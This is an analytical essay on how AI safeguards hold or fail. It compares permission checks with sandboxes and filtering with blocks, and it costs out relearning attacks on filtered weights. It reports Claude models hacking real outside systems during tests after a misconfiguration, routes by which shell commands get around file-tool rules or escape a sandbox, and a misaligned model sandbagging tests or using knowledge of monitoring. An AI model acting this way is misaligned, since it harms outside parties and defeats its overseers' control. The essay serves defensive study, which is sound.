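This inventory covers one session of one agent, which classified the tools from their descriptions. It also leaves out any approval that the harness requires for individual calls. But the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, confirms the main point. Anthropic says that the program enforces the permission rules whatever the model tries to do, and that denying a whole tool hides it from the model. Anthropic also warns that restricting the web-fetching tool doesn't cut off the network while the shell is available. A rule against reading a file also doesn't stop a script from opening it.

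The University of Vermont likewise advises that Claude Code can reach a user's files through its file tools or the shell, and that controlling one doesn't automatically control the other. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports this weakness in coding agents from three companies. The agents' file checks apply only to particular tools, so shell commands can bypass them.

A better place for the check is the operating system, which every command has to go through. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that works this way. According to Anthropic, it limits which files and websites shell commands and the programs they start can reach. However, the built-in file and web tools run outside the sandbox. To isolate everything from the rest of the computer, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine.

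A model may also be able to combine two tools to do something that neither allows alone. For example, a user can exempt a trusted command from the sandbox, but Anthropic warns that if the command acts on a file in the working directory, Claude may be able to write that file and then run it outside the sandbox.

Finding every route is difficult even in an ordinary program. Takashita planted eight forbidden routes in a trading application. A check that searched for forbidden names found two of the routes, while one that traced every path through the code found all eight. But when Takashita first ran the path-tracing check on another application, it found only 3 of the 11 places where outside input could reach a dangerous function, because it missed some connections between parts of the program.

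*Metis* (2026) describes a design that applies the same permission check to five routes an agent can use to make changes, including a built-in writing tool, the shell and plug-in tools. The check made the right decision in all ten test cases, one permitted and one forbidden for each route. The developers chose the routes in advance, so the test doesn't show whether the check would work on a route they hadn't thought of.

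### When the surroundings are not as described

Isolation can also fail because of a setup mistake. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August.

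Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't restrict it. Similarly, according to the Claude Code documentation, instructions influence what the model tries but don't change what the program allows. Lecture slides from UT Austin define a boundary as limits that hold "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing". The models in these tests had no such boundary. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

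The false description explains only part of the models' behaviour. Anthropic found that the models tended to ignore or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company from the test network.

The models needed no retraining to do this because their hacking ability was already in the weights. Isolation could only keep them away from real targets, so when it failed, the whole ability was immediately available. But if a guard around a filtered model fails, the model still lacks the knowledge the developer filtered out.

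The guarantee from isolation therefore holds only if the surroundings are as described, which someone has to check. For example, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, the program by default runs commands without it, which is the opposite of what Saltzer and Schroeder recommend. Users can set the program to stop instead, and Anthropic's documentation suggests test commands to confirm that the sandbox is working. After the incidents, Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as serious. It describes secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers of protection.

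### Giving a filtered model the source text

Data filtering has the opposite weakness, because a tool can put the missing knowledge in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers related to biological threats and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory, other people would find hard, and anyone could easily answer after reading the abstract. The models took the test twice, once from memory ("closed-book") and once with the abstract in the prompt ("open-book").

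The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when given the abstracts. Filtering had removed facts about the subject but not the ability to read about it. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer, because the technique disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from.

Filtering and circuit breaking therefore compensate for each other's weaknesses. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, every defence failed, including the two combined. Fine-tuning presumably undid the circuit breaking, and the abstracts supplied what the filter had left out.

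*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) gives further evidence that a model can work with facts it doesn't store. Researchers trained models on anonymised text to make them memorise as little as possible and rely on the documents they were given. The largest scored 3.8% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, compared with 40.3% for a similar model with ordinary training. But when answering from a supplied text, these models estimated their chances of being right more accurately than ordinary models did.

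O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find hazardous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model probably adds little. This argument is convincing for questions like theirs, which anyone could answer from the abstract. It is less convincing for kinds of help the experiment didn't test, such as an agent searching thousands of papers, combining their findings and explaining them to someone who couldn't follow the originals.

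They also see an advantage for providers that keep their weights private. Such a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use research for trusted users, such as virologists, but not for anyone else. This would take the capability away from other users, provided they had no other way to give the model the same text, such as an open web search or pasting a paper into the prompt. Withholding the database would achieve little with an unfiltered model, because it could answer many questions from memory.

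## Which guarantee does each threat call for?

The guarantee a developer needs depends on what access the other party has to the model. For most users of a hosted model, a good block is enough. A provider can also give virologists a database and withhold it from everyone else, but only while it controls the model, because anyone who holds the weights can connect the model to whatever they like. Only removal protects against someone with the weights, and only up to a limited amount of effort to recover the knowledge. Legal requests for deletion differ because they concern particular data, not what the model can do.

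### Accidents in ordinary use

Some people come across unwanted material without looking for it. A child asks an image generator for a beach scene and gets a nude, or a student asks about vaccines and gets more detail about a virus than they should. Nobody is attacking the model in these cases, so any block that works on ordinary requests is enough, even though the weights still hold the material. Refusal training, a cross-attention edit or an output filter can each provide one.

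Testers should measure the failure rate on a large sample of real requests. If they find no failures in n independent requests, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. For 3,000 requests, that limit is 0.1%. A service with a million requests a day could still have up to 1,000 failures a day at that rate, so a few hundred test prompts provide little evidence about a popular product. Testers should also count the harmless requests that the model refuses, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

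### A hostile user with only prompts

A hostile user can reword a request, paste in documents and try many times, but can't retrain the model or switch off the provider's filters. Blocks can work against such a user, though none works every time. Unlike the developer of an open model, the provider can also detect an attack, close the account and repair the block for everyone.

Removal gives some extra protection against this attacker, but only for knowledge the attacker can't supply. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with strings of tokens optimised to draw out correct answers, and on average filtering withstood these attacks better than circuit breaking did. But a filtered model can still use any text the attacker pastes in.

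A benchmark score is poor evidence for this threat because the questions don't adapt. In a better test, skilled people attack the whole service, including its filters, and report how many attempts and hours each success took. The result becomes outdated as people invent new attacks, so the provider has to repeat the test.

### A customer who can fine-tune

A customer who fine-tunes a model through a provider chooses the training examples. If the model's safeguard is a block in the weights, screening those examples for hazardous content won't protect it, because fine-tuning on ordinary text can undo the block. Organisations routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, so a customer could easily undo the block by accident.

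Two safeguards can still work when a customer trains the model. The provider can remove the knowledge, or it can wait until the customer's training has finished and then add a block, which the customer can't remove. This block could be an output filter or the late round of unlearning that Li and colleagues proposed.

To show that a safeguard survives fine-tuning, a provider should fine-tune the protected model first on unrelated text and then on text close to the hazardous subject, testing it after each round. The first test shows whether customers will break the safeguard by accident. For the second, the provider also needs to compare the result with that of a model never trained on the hazardous subject.

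### Someone who holds the weights

Anyone who downloads or steals the weights can discard the outside filters and undo refusal or circuit breaking with a little training. Removal is the remaining defense, and its strength depends on how much effort it would take to put the knowledge back.

O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rental price of an H200 at $6.88 an hour on 28 November. The attack would therefore cost

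34 × $6.88 ≈ $234

The price had risen 14.7% in a week, so the same attack would have cost about $204 seven days earlier. Long rentals can be cheaper. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) reports a price of $13,200 a month for four of the chips. Over a 730-hour month, that is about $4.52 per chip-hour, or $154 for the attack.

The table lists this alongside other costs from the same project. The last two rows use EconoTimes' price for the older H100 chip, $2.95 an hour.

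| Task | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps of fine-tuning, enough to undo most earlier safeguards | 1.7 | $12 |
| The full attack of about 10,000 steps | 34 | $234 |
| Filtering the training data | 2,880 | $8,500 |
| Training one model from scratch | 15,600 | $46,000 |

The filtering figure comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who report that the run occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half. The filter needed little computation, so the chips were probably far from fully used.

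The first two rows differ mainly in whether the attack worked, since the difference in cost is trivial. A $12 attack works against a block, but the filtered models largely withstood one that cost $234. Nobody has measured what a complete recovery would cost.

Larger models cost more to attack. Amazon Ergo, an open-weight model released in December 2026, uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, eight times the total in each of O'Brien and colleagues' models. If the computing cost grows in proportion, the same attack would take about 271 chip-hours and cost about $1,900. The true cost would be higher because all 1.1 trillion parameters have to fit in memory at once, which requires many chips and someone who knows how to train a model across them. Even several times $1,900 would not stop a determined group.

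### Data and expertise

Removal has a much larger effect on the data an attacker needs. Undoing a block takes no special text, but restoring filtered knowledge takes text that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 305 million tokens, which came from two passes through a collection of about 150 million tokens in more than 24,000 documents. The researchers got this collection ready-made from the makers of WMDP, who give it only to people who register. An attacker without access would have to assemble something similar.

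Someone also has to choose the documents for retraining and judge whether the retrained model's answers are right. A person who can do both already knows much of the subject and needs the model less. So removal protects best against people with bad intentions and little training, whom a model would otherwise help most. It protects much less against a state laboratory, which already has the papers and the experts.

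Retraining may not be the easiest attack. Someone who has the right documents can put them in the prompt, which takes very little compute. O'Brien and colleagues' 34 chip-hours are therefore the compute needed for one attack on a filtered model, and a sensible attacker might choose a different one.

### Using another open model

An attacker who finds that one model lacks a capability can look for another model that has it, so the benefit of removing a capability depends on what other developers have released.

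*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight models and the best publicly available closed models. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

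The lag grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months from January to about May 2026.

In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported this result on 23 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public, so the gap may have changed.

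The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Such a model is inexpensive to use. In another analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do one kind of advanced offensive work for roughly $1,000 per result. Someone who can get those results from a model as it stands has little reason to retrain a different one whose developer removed hacking material.

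These lags suggest that when a single developer removes a capability, the removal provides months of protection at most if competitors release equally strong models that still have it. The protection could last much longer if the developers of all the leading open models removed the capability, but that would require companies in different countries to agree, and the lag figures give no reason to expect that.

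The lag may be the wrong measure for facts. A general index mostly measures reasoning and programming, where new models are much better than old ones. But an older open model may already contain the same fact about a virus as a stronger one. A user could copy the older model's answer into a stronger, filtered model and use the stronger model for the reasoning. This would be clumsy, and the older model's errors would carry over with its facts. Still, a developer deciding whether to filter should check what information on the subject existing open models can already supply, and none of the indexes above measures that for biology.

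### A legal right to deletion

A person who asks a company to delete their data may not care what the model can do. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it, the company processed it unlawfully, or the person withdraws consent.

Suppose a company trains a model on a man's blog post about his kidney disease, and he objects. The company could train the model to refuse questions about him, but the post would still influence the weights. If the company instead retrained the model without the post, that influence would be gone. The model would still know about kidney disease from thousands of other documents, which nobody objects to.

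The case is harder if a newspaper has also written about the man's illness, because a model retrained without the blog post can still connect him with the disease. That retraining is enough if his right covers only the post, but if it covers the information about him, the company also has to find the newspaper article, and the task becomes more like removing a fact.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a position that fits neither version exactly. In an opinion on AI models, it said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A company that calls its model anonymous has to show that the likelihood of anyone extracting people's data from it is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board also said that authorities may order a company to erase unlawfully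 processed data or, in some cases, the model itself.

The phrase "reasonably likely" limits which means of extraction count, as the attacker's budget does in a claim of removal. Access therefore matters too. Users of a hosted model have fewer means than people who can download the weights, so the same model might pass the test when hosted and fail it when its weights can be downloaded. But the test concerns what people can extract, so a company might meet it while the data still influences the weights, and meeting it would not necessarily satisfy a request for erasure.

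Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) also match the guarantee to the purpose in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods. They suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, whereas keeping harmful knowledge from users may only require suppressing the output. The first claim is reasonable, but the second holds only for hosted models. If the model is open, a user could recover the harmful knowledge with one cheap fine-tuning run, so the guarantee a developer needs depends on how the model is released as well as on the purpose.

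The intention behind a method also doesn't show whether it removes knowledge or suppresses it. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent as intended to remove knowledge and RMU as intended to suppress it. They acknowledge that many methods intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it, and the relearning results support this.

Deletion also requires a different kind of evidence. Thudi and colleagues argued that no test of the finished model can prove that a document had no influence. A record of the procedure can support that claim by showing which data went into training, when the company removed the disputed data, and which model it trained afterwards. An auditor can check this record, but only if the company kept it from the start.

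Retraining is the clean solution, but the cost per person depends on how many requests the company handles together. Retraining one small model costs $46,000, so doing it separately for each person would be absurd. If 1,000 people's requests share one retraining, it comes to $46 each. Frontier models cost vastly more to train, which is why companies would like approximate unlearning to count as fulfilling these requests. Ren and colleagues list handling a long series of requests among the practical problems that such methods have yet to solve.

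### A model that works against its developer

In the cases so far, a person wants something from the model, but some safety researchers also worry about a model that pursues goals its developers never intended and uses its own knowledge to do so. That knowledge might include how companies monitor their models, what safety tests usually look like, or how to break into a computer system. These researchers argue that developers should remove such information from the weights, so that a model with bad intentions would be limited by what it doesn't know.

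Refusal training offers little protection against a model acting on its own plan, because it shapes how the model responds to users' requests, and in this case there is no request. A block that scrambles the model's processing of a subject is better, because it works regardless of the model's goals. But the block may fail if the model can get someone to fine-tune it or has the tools to train a copy of itself.

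If the information is absent, the model has to find it again. Some facts, such as which tests a particular company runs, are almost impossible to work out from scratch. A capable model could derive others with enough thought, but this takes time, and current models do much of their thinking in written text that a monitor can read. Keeping information out of a model therefore helps even if the model can later derive it, because deriving it involves steps that a monitor can see.

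Removal alone isn't enough if the model can find the missing facts through a web search, so it has to be combined with tool restrictions. General abilities such as planning and programming can't be removed, because the model's usefulness depends on them. Models can also work out more for themselves as they improve, so removal might offer very little protection with a sufficiently capable one.

A model that knows nothing about monitoring is also less useful, because it can't help improve monitoring. A developer could use a version without this knowledge for most work and keep one that has more of it for a few tasks under closer supervision.

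When the threat is the model itself rather than a human attacker, the model might pretend not to know the answers to test questions, so wrong answers wouldn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger's method of retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others is more convincing. The retraining rewards right answers, which should make the model try on the remaining questions too, even if it was holding back before.

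### The threats side by side

| Threat | What the other party can touch | What can hold | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in ordinary use | Nothing on purpose | Any block that works on ordinary requests | Failure rate on a large sample of real requests |
| Hostile user with prompts | Prompts, pasted text, repeated attempts | Several blocks, plus monitoring of accounts | Attacks by skilled testers on the whole service, with the effort each took |
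| Customer who fine-tunes | Training examples | Removal, or a block added after the customer's training | Tests after retraining on unrelated and on related text |
| Holder of the weights | Everything | Removal, up to a budget | Many relearning attacks, with a never-trained comparison |
| Person with a right to deletion | Nothing in the model; can make a legal request | Retraining without the data, or an equivalent procedure | Records of the data and the training |
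| Misaligned model | Its own knowledge, reasoning and tools | Removal, with tool restrictions and monitoring | Retraining on some facts and testing others |

### Should developers prefer removal?

For specialised facts, removal is generally the safer choice, as the table might suggest, because a protection that withstands an attacker with the weights should also withstand one with only prompts. This doesn't hold if the prompt supplies the facts. The argument for removal is strongest when a developer plans to publish the weights, but it also applies to closed models, whose weights may be stolen.

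A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the risk of theft can matter. Suppose a hosted model's block fails against a serious attacker 1% of the time, and there is a 5% chance that the attacker gets hold of the weights, after which the block always fails. The overall chance of failure is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 6%

Making the block ten times as reliable lowers the total only to about 5.1%. Better security or removal would lower it more. If the chance of theft were 0.1%, the total would be about 1.1%, and improving the block would be the sensible choice.

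Blocks also have advantages. A developer can add one to a finished model in hours and at little expense. With data filtering, the developer has to decide what to leave out before training begins, and may have to retrain the model after a mistake. The developer can lift a block that does more harm than good, change it when a new danger appears, or vary it between users. Methods that confine knowledge of a subject to separable weights, such as GRAM, are designed to combine these advantages with removal, but they too require the developer to choose the subjects before training.

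Attackers and defenders often use the same knowledge, which makes it more valuable to be able to reverse an intervention. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated and says the industry shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities. He says attackers adapt faster than defenders; for example, a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

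They disagree mainly about who makes better use of a capability that everyone has, and the answer probably differs between subjects. In cybersecurity, defenders can use an attacker's methods to find and repair their own weaknesses. A hospital or an ordinary company seems to have less use for detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. The few laboratories that need it could use a hosted model whose provider lifts the block for them. The case for removing knowledge from open-weight models is therefore much stronger in specialised biology than in hacking. Filtering also works better in biology.

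### What two layers add up to

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues recommend using several, citing the safety engineering principle of defence in depth, also called the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, but a stack of them may have no hole that goes all the way through.

Suppose each of two layers fails 10% of the time. People often multiply the two figures and conclude that both fail together only 1% of the time. The correct formula is

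P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The second factor is 10% only if the failures are independent. If the second layer fails in half the cases that defeat the first, both fail 5% of the time. If it fails in all of them, both fail 10% of the time, and the second layer adds no protection. Layers can also do better than they would if their failures were independent, and they never fail together if each catches everything the other misses.

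Safeguards in AI models have good reason to fail together, because the same attacker faces both. Suppose one attempt in 20 comes from an expert who gets past any layer, and everyone else gets past a given layer one time in 19. Each layer then fails 10% of the time overall:

1/20 + (19/20) × (1/19) = 10%

For the non-experts, failures are independent, so they beat both layers one time in 361. The experts always do. Together that gives

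1/20 + (19/20) × (1/361) ≈ 5.3%

A third layer of the same kind would bring it to about 5.0%, rather than the 0.1% you would get by simple multiplication. More layers stop more amateurs, but the experts, who are likely to be the most dangerous attackers, still get through.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. Even if the failures are independent and an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped them needs fewer attempts. They can beat the first layer in ten attempts on average, keep the method that worked, and beat the second in another ten. That averages 20 attempts, compared with 100 for someone who has to beat both layers at once. A provider can counter this by giving the same answer whichever layer stopped the request, and by closing the accounts of people who keep trying.

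The number of layers also depends on the threat. A hosted model with refusal training, circuit breaking and an output filter has three layers against a user with prompts, but none of them is much protection against someone with the weights. Data filtering gives that attacker a different kind of obstacle, though fine-tuning combined with supplied text still got past it in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

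A developer who wants to claim the 1% figure has to run the same attacks against both layers and count how often both fail. Five hundred attacks would be enough to distinguish a true rate of 1%, which would give about 5 joint failures, from a rate of 5%, which would give about 25. But the attacks must include ones that experts would use, or the test will measure only how well the layers stop non-experts.
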